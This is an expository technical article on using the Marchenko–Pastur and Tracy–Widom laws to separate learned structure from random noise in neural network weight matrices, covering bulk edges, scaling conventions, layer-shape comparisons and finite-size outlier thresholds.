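# Telling learned structure from noise in weight matrices with the Marchenko–Pastur and Tracy–Widom laws

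## Why trained weights are compared with random matrices

A neural network's weights start out as random numbers, and training then changes them. Researchers can therefore work out how a trained weight matrix would look if it held only noise, and search for learned structure where the real matrix looks different. They take this baseline from two results in random matrix theory, the study of large matrices of random numbers. The Marchenko–Pastur law describes the range of factors by which a large random matrix stretches vectors, and the Tracy–Widom law describes how much the largest of those factors varies from one random matrix to the next.

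### Weight matrices and singular values

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's list of numbers by a weight matrix, whose entries are called weights, then adds a list of constants (the biases) and applies a simple function to every entry of the result, often one that replaces negative entries with zero. *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (Thamm, Staats and Rosenow, 2022) gives a small example, an image classifier that takes in the 3,072 pixel values of a picture, passes them through three layers of 512 numbers each and outputs ten scores, one per class of picture. The two matrices between the 512-number layers are square and have 262,144 weights each. Language models use larger matrices. Their attention layers, which mix information between positions in a text, contain four matrices called query, key, value and output.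 In Meta's LLaMA-2-7B, each of the four has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns.

Structure is hard to see in 262,144 separate numbers, so it helps to use the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix W as the product USVᵀ. Here U and V are rotations (possibly with a reflection), and S has non-negative numbers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. This means that W has a set of perpendicular input directions, and it sends each one to its own output direction while multiplying its length by a factor s, called a singular value. The larger s is, the more an input along that direction affects the layer's output, and an input along a direction with s near zero almost vanishes.

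The matrix W has m rows and n columns, with m ≤ n. A taller matrix can be transposed to fit this form without changing its singular values. W then has m singular values, and the full set of them, or of their squares, is its spectrum. The aspect ratio β = m/n is 1 for a square matrix and shrinks as n grows relative to m. The variance of the random entries is σ². Each squared singular value s² is an eigenvalue of the square matrix WWᵀ, meaning that WWᵀ scales the matching output direction by s² without turning it. Most of the relevant theorems are stated for these eigenvalues, so papers use both s and s². Many papers also divide WWᵀ by n, which divides every eigenvalue by n, and some use the inverse aspect ratio Q = n/m. Because of these different conventions, formulas that look different across papers often describe the same edge.

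The squares of a matrix's singular values add up to the sum of the squares of its entries, so the size of the weights fixes the total and their arrangement determines how it is divided among the singular values. For example, if a 512 × 512 matrix is filled with +1 and −1 in a chequerboard pattern, every row is a copy of the top row or its negative. The matrix therefore responds to only one input direction, and its only nonzero singular value is 512. Putting the same entries in random order leaves the sum of squares at 262,144, but the largest singular value drops to about 45 and the rest spread out between that value and zero. The result is called a shuffled matrix, and it is one of the simplest controls for checking whether a set of weights has structure.

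### Why a spectrum needs a null model

Most networks begin training with weight matrices of independent random numbers. Thamm and colleagues used the common Glorot scheme, which gives the entries of an m × n weight matrix a variance of 2/(m + n), and set the biases to zero. They drew the weights from a uniform distribution and noted that a Gaussian would have led to the same distribution of singular values. The theory is usable largely because it doesn't depend on the exact distribution of the initial weights, which varies between software packages.

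A freshly initialised matrix contains no learned structure, yet its singular values vary widely. With m = n = 512, the Glorot variance is 1/512. The matrix stretches a direction chosen in advance by a factor close to 1, but its random entries happen to stretch one direction by nearly 2 and shrink others almost to nothing. An analyst who didn't know the matrix was random might think the top few directions were important. A fixed cut-off would not help, because multiplying every weight by ten multiplies every singular value by ten without adding information.

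To tell learned structure from noise, an analyst needs to know what chance alone would produce in a matrix of the same shape and variance. A null model provides this baseline by assuming there is no learned structure and making definite predictions that data can contradict. For weight matrices, the null model assumes that the entries are independent random numbers with mean zero and a common variance σ². Under this assumption, the Marchenko–Pastur law gives the limiting distribution of the squared singular values as the matrix grows while β stays fixed. The version in *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko–Pastur Distribution* (2026) also requires a finite fourth moment, which excludes entries that take extreme values too often. The limiting distribution lies entirely inside a band with sharp ends.

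Thamm and colleagues call random matrices a "zero information hypothesis" and treat deviations from it as signs of information specific to the system. They note that the approach was used on nuclear spectra, stock-market correlations and biological networks before it was applied to neural networks. *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices* (Nishikawa, Shimizu and Hashiguchi, 2025) adds acoustic signal processing and single-cell measurements. In those fields the matrix usually holds data, and noise enters through measurement or limited samples, whereas the noise in a neural network's weights comes from the random values deliberately assigned before training.

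### Bulk, edge and outlier in one trained layer

Martin and Mahoney (2018), in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network with three layers of 512 units on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, for up to 100 passes through the data. They compared the singular values of one 512 × 512 weight matrix before and after training. Before training, their histogram had the shape of a quarter circle, and the squared values stopped abruptly near 3.2. After training, most of the histogram still formed a quarter circle of about the same width, but several values stood apart to its right, and the largest had a square of about 7.2.

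The singular values inside the band that the Marchenko–Pastur law predicts are called the bulk. The upper end of the band is the bulk edge, or simply the edge, which here is 3.2 in squared singular values, or about 1.8 in singular values. An outlier is a singular value that exceeds the edge by more than random fluctuation in a finite matrix can explain. The value at 7.2 is an outlier because fluctuation at this matrix size is far too small to move a singular value that far above the edge.

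The total of the squared singular values hardly changed during training, so the weights as a whole had not grown, but a larger share of that total went to a few directions. Cruder summaries, such as the matrix entropy that Martin and Mahoney also computed, show this less clearly. The entropy is 1 when a matrix spreads its total evenly over all directions, and for this layer it fell only from roughly 0.92 to just below 0.91, because a handful of singular values among 512 has little effect on an average.

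For a square matrix with the nominal Glorot variance of 1/512, the edge formula gives 4, which is higher than the actual edge of 3.2. Martin and Mahoney started from a version of the Glorot scheme that discards extreme draws, which lowers the variance and probably explains the gap. Anyone using the nominal variance would have missed every outlier between 3.2 and 4.

### The noise-plus-signal model

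Martin and Mahoney describe a trained matrix as the sum of a random matrix and a correction that training added, W ≈ W_rand + Δ_sig. Nishikawa and colleagues use the same decomposition and specify that the noise matrix has independent entries with mean zero and finite variance, and that the signal matrix holds the information the network uses to predict.

The way networks learn gives some justification for treating a trained matrix as a random matrix plus a structured one. In *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks*, Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon (2026) write the trained matrix as the random starting matrix plus a long series of updates. Each update is a column holding the error signal that came back to the layer for some training example, times a row holding the activations that entered the layer for that example. This product acts on only one direction, so it has a single non-zero singular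 value. If training keeps pushing along the same few directions, the updates add up there until they are strong enough for a singular value to leave the bulk.

Standard theorems for such sums mostly assume that signal and noise are independent. In a network they cannot be, because the error signals and activations depend on the random initial weights. Lauditi and colleagues worked out the theory for signals that depend on the noise in this way. They find that when the number of updates stays fixed as the matrix grows, the Marchenko–Pastur bulk remains and the outliers sit at positions their equations predict. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, with widths from 256 to 2,048 channels, the bulk stayed in place as predicted while a few singular values detached from it.

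In the same study, larger tasks gave different results. In an image network trained on ImageNet, a much larger dataset with many more classes, the bulk moved to the left and grew a tail past the edge. In GPT-style language models trained on four billion tokens of web text, a constant bulk with a few outliers did not describe the spectrum. The study's possible explanation is the number of outputs. A language model chooses among about 50,000 tokens, while one of the models had a width of 768, so training may change the matrix in about as many directions as it has. The theory for this case covers only a single training step in a simplified network without non-linear functions, so the explanation is tentative. Whatever the cause, the split into a random start and a few learned directions needs to be checked for each matrix in a language model.

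Splitting a weight matrix into signal and noise makes a statistical claim, that the noise entries are independent of each other, and a functional one, that the noise part contributes nothing to what the network does. Even where the split fits, the second claim does not follow from the first. Thamm and colleagues give a counterexample in which one network with random weights, the teacher, labels a set of inputs, and a second network of the same design, the student, is trained to reproduce the labels. A perfect student ends up with weights that match the null model, because the teacher's weights were random. Those weights contain everything there was to learn, but no spectral test would detect it. Martin and Mahoney make the related point about ordinary training that a good Marchenko–Pastur fit does not show that W is random, only that any signal in it is too weak to appear in the spectrum.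 An outlier is therefore evidence against pure noise, but the absence of outliers is only weak evidence that a matrix contains nothing learned.

### Where the method came from, and its steps

In 1967, Vladimir Marchenko and Leonid Pastur published their law for the distribution of eigenvalues of certain random matrices. In statistics, Johnstone's spiked-covariance model describes a bulk of noise eigenvalues with a few larger ones outside it. Martin and Mahoney applied this model to neural networks in 2018 and found that it fit small or older networks much better than the larger ones of the time.

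A user of the method today goes through roughly these steps:

1. Take one weight matrix, note m and n, and compute its singular values. The weights of a convolutional layer, which slides small filters across an image, form a four-dimensional array, and the user has to reshape it into a matrix first. Nishikawa and colleagues warn against reshapings that leave one side very short.
2. Estimate σ from the trained matrix. The value at initialisation may no longer hold, and the variance of all the entries includes the signal.
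3. Compute the bulk edge, σ(√n + √m), from that estimate and the shape of the matrix.
4. Add a margin for finite size, which the Tracy–Widom law supplies, because the largest singular value of a pure-noise matrix can fall slightly beyond the edge.
5. Check that the null model is a fair description of the bulk, for instance by laying the Marchenko–Pastur curve over the histogram.
6. Count the singular values above the threshold, and test the count on matrices where the answer is known, such as a shuffled copy or random noise with a planted signal.

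Published work often omits parts of this comparison, such as the margin for finite matrix size. In *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) applied the method to attention matrices from eleven pretrained models. They estimated σ² from the median squared singular value and counted everything above the plain Marchenko–Pastur edge, without a finite-size margin. They call the resulting split a diagnostic proxy and say it does not prove that everything below the threshold is noise. Nishikawa and colleagues add the Tracy–Widom margin because, they argue, using a threshold derived for infinitely large matrices can misclassify random components of a finite matrix as signal.

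## Computing the bulk edges from the matrix's shape

One line of arithmetic gives the bulk edge from m, n and σ. The calculation is easy to get wrong because papers state the formula for matrices scaled in different ways, and because the weights of one layer can often be arranged into more than one matrix.

### The Marchenko–Pastur law

Take an m × n matrix W, with m ≤ n, whose entries are independent draws from one distribution with mean zero, variance σ² and a finite fourth moment. Let m and n grow together so that β = m/n settles at a fixed number. The histogram of the values x = s²/n then converges, with probability one, to a curve with the density

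f(x) = √((λ₊ − x)(x − λ₋)) / (2πσ²βx)  for x between λ₋ and λ₊,

and zero everywhere else. The ends of the band are

λ₋ = σ²(1 − √β)²  and  λ₊ = σ²(1 + √β)².

The mean of x is σ² for every matrix shape, since the squared singular values add up to the sum of the squared entries. The variance of x is βσ⁴, so a larger β means a wider spread. Because the convergence holds with probability one, a single large matrix is enough to see the curve. This matters because a trained network has only one copy of each weight matrix.

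The Marchenko–Pastur law describes the histogram of singular values as a whole. Five stray values among a million would not change the limit, so the law doesn't guarantee that the largest singular value of a noise matrix stays at the edge. A separate theorem guarantees this, but it requires the entries to have a finite fourth moment. *Self-Distillation is Optimal Among Spectral Shrinkage Estimators* (2026), for example, states the law for independent, identically distributed entries with conditions only on their mean and variance, which is enough for the shape of the histogram but not for counting outliers.

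The histogram of singular values converges quickly to the Marchenko–Pastur limit. *Local Marchenko-Pastur law at the hard edge of the Sample Covariance ensemble* (2022) cites a proof that, for a matrix of roughly N × N, the average cumulative histogram differs from the limit by order 1/N. With N singular values, this difference amounts to a few singular values, however large the matrix.

### Where the formula comes from

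The usual derivation works with a function that encodes the histogram. Let A = WWᵀ/n, whose eigenvalues are the m values x₁, …, x_m. The Stieltjes transform of their histogram is

g(z) = (1/m) · Σ 1/(xᵢ − z),

where z = x + iη is a complex number with η > 0. The imaginary part of g(x + iη), divided by π, is a blurred histogram in which each eigenvalue has become a bump of width about η. As η shrinks to zero the blur disappears and the density is left. *A short proof of the Marchenko-Pastur theorem* (2015) relies on a standard theorem that if g(z) converges at every such z, the histogram converges too. The problem is now to find the limit of g.

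The sum in g(z) is the trace of the matrix (A − z)⁻¹, which mathematicians call the resolvent, so g is the average of the resolvent's diagonal entries. To get at one of these entries, separate one row of W from the rest. Call that row w and the matrix of remaining rows B, both divided by √n. An identity from linear algebra, which *Local Marchenko-Pastur Law at the Hard Edge of Sample Covariance Matrices* (2012) writes for columns instead of rows, makes the matching diagonal entry equal to

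1 / ( |w|² − z − wBᵀ(BBᵀ − z)⁻¹Bwᵀ ).

This expression is exact. Randomness then simplifies both of the terms that contain w:

- |w|² is the average of n squared entries, so it approaches σ².
- The long term approaches its average over w, because w is independent of B. That average is σ²/n times the trace of Bᵀ(BBᵀ − z)⁻¹B, and the trace works out as (m − 1) plus z times the trace of (BBᵀ − z)⁻¹. Taking away one row among many barely changes the Stieltjes transform, so the whole term tends to σ²β(1 + zg).

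Every row leads to the same limit, so the average g obeys

g = 1 / ( σ² − z − σ²β(1 + zg) ).

Mathematicians call this a self-consistent equation, because g appears on both sides. Multiplying out gives an ordinary quadratic,

σ²βz·g² + (z − σ²(1 − β))·g + 1 = 0,

and the quantity under the square root in its solution factors into (z − λ₋)(z − λ₊), with the same λ₋ and λ₊ as above. When z is a real number x between the two, that product is negative and g acquires an imaginary part of size √((λ₊ − x)(x − λ₋)) / (2σ²βx). Division by π gives the density. When x lies outside the band the product is positive, g is real, and the density is zero. So the sharp edges are the points where a quadratic changes from complex to real solutions.

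A quadratic has two solutions, and *The local relaxation flow approach to universality of the local statistics* (2009) notes that only one of them can be close to the transform g of the actual matrix. This is because each term 1/(xᵢ − z) in g has a positive imaginary part whenever z does, so g does too.

A full proof also has to bound the errors in the approximations. The 2015 proof does this by first showing that g for a random matrix stays close to its average, then that the average converges. *Proof Methods in Random Matrix Theory* (2022) gives a complete proof along these lines and another that computes the averages of x, x², x³ and so on instead of using g.

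The derivation reduced the long term to σ²β(1 + zg) by assuming that each row is independent of all the others. If training has pushed many rows of a layer towards a common pattern, that step fails, and the size of the error depends on the number and strength of such patterns.

### The edges in singular values

Since s = √(nx), the band for the singular values themselves runs from

σ(√n − √m)  to  σ(√n + √m).

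The bulk's midpoint, σ√n, depends only on the longer side of the matrix, and its half-width, σ√m, depends only on the shorter side. Geometrically, each row of W is a random vector of length close to σ√n. A few such vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, so the matrix stretches every direction they span by about the same factor. Adding rows creates more chance overlaps between them, which spread out the stretching factors.

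A 1024 × 4096 matrix with σ = 0.02, close to the 0.0198 that the Glorot scheme would give it, has bulk edges at 0.02 × (64 − 32) = 0.64 and 0.02 × (64 + 32) = 1.92. A 4096 × 4096 matrix with the same σ has edges at 0 and 0.02 × (64 + 64) = 2.56, although its entries are no larger and its rows have the same typical length, 1.28. A singular value of 2.2 would therefore be an outlier in the 1024 × 4096 matrix but inside the bulk of the square one.

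In the table, n = 4096 and σ = 0.02 are fixed and the number of rows varies. The last column is the width of the band divided by its midpoint, which equals 2√β.

| β | Shape | Lower edge | Upper edge | Relative band width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4096 × 4096 | 0 | 2.56 | 2.00 |
| 1/2 | 2048 × 4096 | 0.37 | 2.19 | 1.41 |
| 1/4 | 1024 × 4096 | 0.64 | 1.92 | 1.00 |
| 1/16 | 256 × 4096 | 0.96 | 1.60 | 0.50 |
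| 1/32 | 128 × 4096 | 1.05 | 1.51 | 0.35 |

For a square matrix the band reaches down to zero, and the density of y = s/√n simplifies to √(4σ² − y²)/(πσ²) for y between 0 and 2σ. This is called the quarter-circle law because the curve is a quarter of a circle when the axes are suitably scaled. The quarter circle that Martin and Mahoney saw before training came from a square layer. Their printed formula has the same prefactor but uses √(4 − ν²), where ν is the singular value. It is correct only when σ = 1, because its curve always ends at 2 instead of 2σ.

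A square matrix's spectrum is better plotted in s than in s². The density of s² diverges at zero, and the resulting spike compresses the rest of the histogram, including the upper edge, which is the edge of interest. Random matrix theorists call zero a "hard edge" in this case because squared singular values cannot be negative, and they call the upper edge "soft" because singular values can exceed it.

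### Errors of convention

Papers give the edge formula for s, s² or s²/n. In the 1024 × 4096 example, the upper edge is 1.92 for s, 3.69 for s² and 0.0009 for s²/n. Martin and Mahoney define their matrix as (1/N)WᵀW, where N is the longer side, but they drop the 1/N when they introduce the Marchenko–Pastur law and still give the edges for the matrix that includes it. A reader who followed that passage literally would compare s² with 0.0009 and wrongly find all 1,024 singular values above the edge.

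Dividing by the wrong dimension is more dangerous because the result can look plausible. If the analyst computes s²/m instead of s²/n and still uses 0.0009 as the edge, the effective threshold on s falls from 1.92 to 0.96. About three-quarters of the singular values of a pure-noise matrix lie above 0.96, so the analyst could wrongly conclude that the layer had learned a great deal.

Confusing Q with β produces the opposite error. Martin and Mahoney write the edges as σ²(1 ± 1/√Q)², which agrees with the formula above because Q = 1/β. For Q = 4 and σ = 1, they give a band of 0.3 to 2.3, rounded from 0.25 to 2.25. Using 4 instead of 1/4 for β makes the upper edge of s²/n four times too high. In the example, this raises the singular-value threshold from 1.92 to 3.84, so outliers between those values are not counted.

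These last two errors vanish when m = n, so tests on square matrices alone do not reveal them. A quick safeguard is to generate a clearly non-square random matrix and confirm that its largest singular value is near σ(√n + √m).

The choice between WWᵀ and WᵀW also causes confusion. As *Quantitative Resolvent Calculus for Sample Covariance Matrices* (2026) sets out, the two products have the same nonzero eigenvalues, and the larger one has extra zeros. For a 1024 × 4096 matrix, WᵀW has 4,096 eigenvalues, of which 3,072 are zero whatever the weights are. Its Marchenko–Pastur density therefore has a point mass of 1 − β = 75% at zero, and the continuous part holds the other 25%. A continuous curve with a total area of 1 would be four times too tall for a histogram of all 4,096 eigenvalues.

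Martin and Mahoney's paper predicts in one place that the smallest singular value is positive when Q > 1, and in another that the distribution has a spike at zero when Q > 1. The first prediction is right for the small product, which is the one they defined, and the spike occurs in the large one. The zeros in the large product come from the matrix's shape, so an analyst who took them for a sign of lost rank would wrongly attribute them to training.

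*Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko–Pastur Distribution* avoids some of this trouble by stating the conversion explicitly as √(Nλ₊), where N is the longer side of the matrix. It denotes the result σ₊, which is the upper edge in singular values, not a standard deviation.

### The Glorot rescaling

Glorot initialisation gives the entries a variance of 2/(m + n), whereas much of the theory assumes 1/n to keep the singular values near 1. If an analyst computes the eigenvalues of WWᵀ without dividing by n and fits the variance under the 1/n convention, the fit returns 2n/(m + n) even for a newly initialised matrix. This value is 1 for a square matrix, 1.6 for a 1024 × 4096 matrix and close to 2 when n is much larger than m.

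Martin and Mahoney warn about this in a footnote and recommend rescaling the fitted variance. They apply the factor √((M + N)/(2N)), with M the shorter side, to σ². That factor is correct for σ, but σ² needs (M + N)/(2N). For the 1024 × 4096 shape, the correct factor is 0.625, which reduces the fitted variance from 1.6 to 1. The printed factor is 0.79, which leaves the variance at about 1.26 and would make the edge in singular values about 12% too high. Again, the error has no effect on a square matrix, because both factors equal 1.

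It is simpler to skip the rescaling and use the variance of the entries, σ², and the unscaled singular values, s. The upper edge is then σ(√n + √m), with no correction. For a Glorot matrix with its nominal variance, this edge is 2 when the matrix is square and 1.90 at β = 1/4, and it approaches √2 as the matrix becomes very elongated. These values depend on β but not on the size of the layer, so they are useful for checking code on a newly initialised network.

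### Choosing which matrix to analyse

A fully connected layer has one obvious matrix to analyze, but an attention layer's weights can be grouped in more than one way. LLaMA-2-7B divides the 4,096 outputs of its query matrix among 32 attention heads, which are units that each look up information in the text independently. The analyst can treat the weights as one 4096 × 4096 matrix or as 32 matrices of 128 × 4096, one per head. With σ = 0.02, the upper edge is 2.56 for the whole matrix and 1.51 for a single head.

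A single head's matrix and the stacked matrix can reveal different structure. By a condition that Martin and Mahoney give, a learned direction pushes a singular value out of the bulk only if its strength (the singular value of the learned part) exceeds σ(mn)^(1/4), which is 0.54 for a single head and 1.28 for the stack of all 32. Suppose training has added to one head's noise a response to a single input direction, with a strength of 1.0. The largest singular value of that head's matrix is then about 1.67, above its edge of 1.51, but the stacked matrix has no outlier because 1.0 is below 1.28. Now suppose that all 32 heads respond to the same input direction, each with a learned strength of only 0.5. No single head has an outlier, but the stacked matrix does, because stacking combines the strengths to 0.5 × √32, or about 2.8. A finding that a layer has "no outliers" therefore needs to include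 the shape of the matrix.

Convolutional layers leave more room for choice. Suppose a layer has 256 input channels, 256 output channels and 3 × 3 filters, which makes 589,824 weights. An analyst could:

- give every output channel one row that holds all its filter weights, for a 256 × 2304 matrix with edges at 32σ and 64σ;
- treat each of the nine filter positions as its own 256 × 256 matrix, with edges at 0 and 32σ;
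- pair one filter dimension with the inputs and the other with the outputs, for a 768 × 768 matrix with edges at 0 and about 55σ.

All the reshaped matrices contain the same weights, and under the null model each edge is correct for its own matrix. But their singular values differ, so their outlier counts may differ too. None of these matrices gives the factors by which the convolution stretches an actual image, because the filters overlap as they slide. The choice of reshape is therefore partly a convention, and an analyst who makes it after seeing the outlier counts could pick the one that shows the most structure.

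Some matrices have too few singular values for a useful comparison with the Marchenko–Pastur law, which describes the shape of a histogram. Martin and Mahoney left out the last layer of LeNet5, an early network for reading handwritten digits, because it has only ten outputs and hence ten singular values.

### Comparing layers of different shape

Layers within a network often have different aspect ratios. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, ends with three fully connected layers whose weight matrices are 9216 × 4096, 4096 × 4096 and 4096 × 1000. If all three had the same σ, their upper edges would be 160σ, 128σ and about 96σ. Neither raw singular values nor summaries that depend on the shape of the spectrum are comparable across these layers.

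Hu, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias*, studied how far shape distorts one such summary. Earlier work had fitted a power law to the largest eigenvalues of each layer and taken the exponent α as a measure of training quality, with a smaller α (a heavier tail) meaning a better-trained layer. Their estimator takes the top k eigenvalues and computes

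α = 1 + k / Σ ln(λᵢ/λ₀),

where λ₀ is the next eigenvalue below the top k. In a narrow band all these ratios are close to 1, the logarithms are small and α comes out large. The Marchenko–Pastur edges even set a floor. In a large pure-noise matrix with β = 1/32, the ratio of the highest to the lowest squared singular value is about 2.04, so α cannot be below about 2.4 whatever k is. A square matrix has no such floor, because its lower edge is zero.

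Untrained networks provide a clean test because their layers can't differ in how much they have learned. Hu and colleagues measured α in randomly initialised versions of two image classifiers, ResNet-34 and VGG-19. The usual method gave markedly higher values for some layers than for others, purely because of the matrices' shapes. The final layer's value also rose as they widened the network, because widening made that layer's matrix more elongated.

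A remedy called FARMS slides a window over each weight matrix and cuts out overlapping submatrices whose aspect ratio is the same for every layer. It then pools their eigenvalues and fits the exponent α to the pooled set. For a convolution, it treats each filter position as a separate matrix, pools the eigenvalues across positions for each window, fits α to each pool and averages the results. On the untrained networks, FARMS gave nearly the same α for every layer, and α no longer changed with network width.

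Most of the study's other evidence is indirect. Hu and colleagues put the new α into existing methods that use α to choose settings for each layer, then checked whether the resulting networks performed better. One of these methods, AlphaPruning, sets the share of weights to delete from each layer. When they deleted 80% of LLaMA-7B's weights, using the SparseGPT algorithm to choose which ones, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) fell from 96.0 with the old α to 79.4 with the new one. At 70%, it fell only from 18.7 to 18.5, less than the spread of 0.4 to 0.5 between runs. For LLaMA-3.1-8B at 85%, the new α did slightly worse, with a perplexity of 411 against 401.

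The FARMS experiments on image classifiers used CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, and TempBalance, which gives layers with a larger α a higher learning rate. TempBalance originally needed exemptions for the first and last layers and others with few eigenvalues. Without those exemptions, the accuracy of VGG-19 dropped from 74.19% to 73.22%. With FARMS, they were no longer needed. This supports the diagnosis that elongated layers caused the problem, although better pruning or training does not by itself show that α measures how well a layer has learned.

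The shape and size of the window also affect the results. Square submatrices gave the best accuracy of the five aspect ratios the study compared, but ResNet-18's accuracy ranged only from 79.13% to 79.53%, with standard deviations of up to 0.28. Window size made more difference in the LLaMA-7B experiment. Windows of 2000 × 2000 gave perplexities between 79 and 87, depending on how many the method sampled, whereas three of the four settings with 500 × 500 windows gave 95.9 or higher, almost the same as the old method.

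Counting outliers does not require subsampling, because σ(√n + √m) already accounts for each matrix's shape. Subsampling can even hurt. If a learned direction is spread evenly over a matrix, halving both sides halves its strength but lowers the noise edge only by a factor of √2, so a modest outlier can fall below the edge in every submatrix. To compare layers, it is enough to divide each singular value by its own layer's edge. Martin and Mahoney's "MP Soft Rank" uses a squared version of this comparison, the squared edge divided by the largest squared singular value. It is about 1 for pure noise and 0.44 for the trained 512 × 512 layer whose edge was at 3.2 and whose largest value was at 7.2.

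## Allowing for finite size with the Tracy–Widom law

The largest singular value of a noise matrix approaches the edge σ(√n + √m) as the matrix grows. In a finite matrix it falls slightly above or below the edge, so an analyst who counts every singular value above the edge as structure will sometimes count noise. The Tracy–Widom law gives the distribution of these deviations, which lets the analyst set a threshold with a known false-alarm rate.

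### Why the largest singular value misses the edge

Just below its upper edge λ₊, the Marchenko–Pastur density at x is proportional to √(λ₊ − x), so few values of s²/n lie close to the edge. *An introduction to random matrix theory* (2017) uses this to estimate roughly where the largest value lies. The expected number of values within a distance δ of the edge is m times the area under the density there, which is proportional to m·δ^(3/2). If this number is well below one, there are probably no values that close to the edge. The distance from the largest value to the edge should therefore be about the δ at which the expected number reaches one, which is proportional to m^(−2/3).

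The exponent depends on how the eigenvalue density falls to zero at the edge. *Financial Applications of Random Matrix Theory* (2009) shows that if the density vanishes like the distance to the edge raised to the power θ, the gap between the largest eigenvalue and the edge shrinks as m^(−1/(1+θ)). This gives 1/m for a density that drops abruptly to zero (θ = 0) and m^(−2/3) for a square-root edge (θ = 1/2).

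In the 1024 × 4096 matrix with σ = 0.02, the strip that should hold one singular value runs from about 1.910 to the edge at 1.920. Its width is about eight times the average spacing between singular values in the bulk. This estimate gives only the order of magnitude, because it applies a smooth curve to a single value, and it doesn't give the probability that the largest singular value exceeds the edge.

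### Johnstone's theorem

Iain Johnstone proved the precise result for real matrices with Gaussian entries in 2001. Ma (2012), in *Accuracy of the Tracy-Widom limits for the extreme eigenvalues*, restates it for entries of variance 1, and a general variance only multiplies both constants by σ². Let s₁ be the largest singular value, and define a centre μ and a scale τ:

μ = σ²(√(n−1) + √m)²

τ = σ²(√(n−1) + √m) · (1/√(n−1) + 1/√m)^(1/3)

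As m and n grow with a fixed ratio, the distribution of (s₁² − μ)/τ converges to the Tracy–Widom law of order 1, written F₁. The scale τ is one Tracy–Widom unit. *Financial Applications of Random Matrix Theory* gives the same limit for non-Gaussian entries that are independent and identically distributed with a finite fourth moment.

F₁ has no elementary formula. The probability that the rescaled value stays below u is

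F₁(u) = exp( −½ ∫ [q(x) + (x − u)·q(x)²] dx ), with the integral running from u to infinity,

where q solves the differential equation q″ = xq + 2q³ and approaches the Airy function, a standard special function, for large x. In practice people use tables. The law has a mean of about −1.21 and a standard deviation of about 1.27. Ma lists its median as −1.27, its 95% point as 0.98 and its 99% point as 2.02. The 99.9% point is about 3.27. It follows from the formula, because for u above 3 the probability of exceeding u is almost exactly half the area under the Airy function beyond u.

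Because the mean is negative, the largest singular value of pure noise usually falls below the edge. *Measuring Cause-Effect with the Variability of the Largest Eigenvalue* (Rodriguez Dominguez, Ramirez Carrillo and Parraga Riquelme, 2023) gives about 83% of the distribution as lying below the centre, 95% below the centre plus one unit, and 99% below the centre plus two. The paper prints the formula for the scale twice, and the second version mistakenly has μ instead of √μ, which makes the unit 96 times too large for a 1024 × 4096 matrix.

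According to *Financial Applications of Random Matrix Theory*, the logarithm of the Tracy–Widom density falls as u^(3/2) above the edge and as |u|³ below it. The eigenvalues of a random matrix repel each other like charges, so the top one can move outwards alone, but it can move far inwards only if it compresses all the others. False outliers can arise only when the top eigenvalue lands above the edge. It lands below more often, and usually by a larger distance, because most of the law lies below the edge. Ma puts the law's 1% point at −3.90, nearly twice as far from the edge as the 99% point.

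Under these figures, a plain edge with no margin would show at least one outlier in about one in six pure-noise matrices. Dewage and colleagues used such an edge for their attention matrices, so their counts are subject to this error. It would usually add only one or two outliers, which matters much more for a matrix with a single outlier than for one with fifty.

### Thresholds for particular matrices

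An analyst who works with s instead of s² needs the unit in s. Near the edge, s² changes 2s times as fast as s, so dividing τ by 2σ(√(n−1) + √m) gives

one unit in s ≈ (σ/2) · (1/√(n−1) + 1/√m)^(1/3).

For the 1024 × 4096 matrix, the cube root is 0.361 and the unit is 0.0036. The edge is 1.920, the 95% threshold is about 1.923, and the 99.9% threshold is about 1.932. The largest singular value of such a noise matrix lies between 1.906 and 1.927 98% of the time.

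The table gives the same calculation for four shapes, all with σ = 0.02. The 64 × 768 matrix has the shape of one attention head in a model of width 768 with twelve heads.

| Shape | Edge | Average largest value | One unit | 95% threshold | 99% threshold | 99.9% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4096 × 4096 | 2.560 | 2.556 | 0.0031 | 2.563 | 2.566 | 2.570 |
| 1024 × 4096 | 1.920 | 1.915 | 0.0036 | 1.923 | 1.927 | 1.932 |
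| 128 × 4096 | 1.506 | 1.500 | 0.0047 | 1.511 | 1.516 | 1.521 |
| 64 × 768 | 0.714 | 0.707 | 0.0054 | 0.719 | 0.725 | 0.731 |

The unit varies little, but its size relative to the edge varies much more. It is 0.12% of the edge for the large square matrix and about 0.8% for the 64 × 768 matrix, where the 99.9% threshold lies 2.4% above the edge. The −2/3 power applies to this relative size, so quadrupling both sides of the 64 × 768 matrix divides it by 4^(2/3), or about 2.5, and brings it to 0.3%.

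For large matrices, using the 99.9% point instead of the 95% point moves the threshold by less than half a percent. A 1% error in σ moves the edge of the 1024 × 4096 matrix by 0.019, which is more than five units, so an accurate σ usually matters more than the choice of percentile.

At the other extreme, the layer that Martin and Mahoney trained had an edge at 3.2 in its squared singular values. For a 512 × 512 matrix with that edge, one unit in s² is about 0.03. The largest squared value, 7.2, is about 127 units above the edge, so no reasonable choice of percentile would change the conclusion about it. The Tracy–Widom margin matters only for values within a few units of the edge.

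The smallest singular value fluctuates around the lower edge in a similar way. Ma shows that the logarithm of its square, suitably rescaled, follows the mirror image of F₁ when the matrix is clearly not square. In the 1024 × 4096 example, the lower edge is 0.64, and one unit on the Tracy–Widom scale corresponds to a change of 0.0025 in the singular value. A different law applies at the hard edge of a square matrix.

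### How well the law works at real sizes

Johnstone's theorem describes the limit of large matrices, so using it on a 64 × 768 matrix needs separate evidence. Ma simulated 40,000 noise matrices for each of twelve shapes and counted how often the largest squared singular value fell below each Tracy–Widom percentile. With 25 × 25 matrices, 95.1% fell below the 95% point and 99.0% below the 99% point. Even 5 × 5 matrices gave 95.3% and 98.9%. The lower tail fits much worse at these sizes (only 0.2% of the 5 × 5 matrices fell below the 5% point), but a test for outliers doesn't use that tail.

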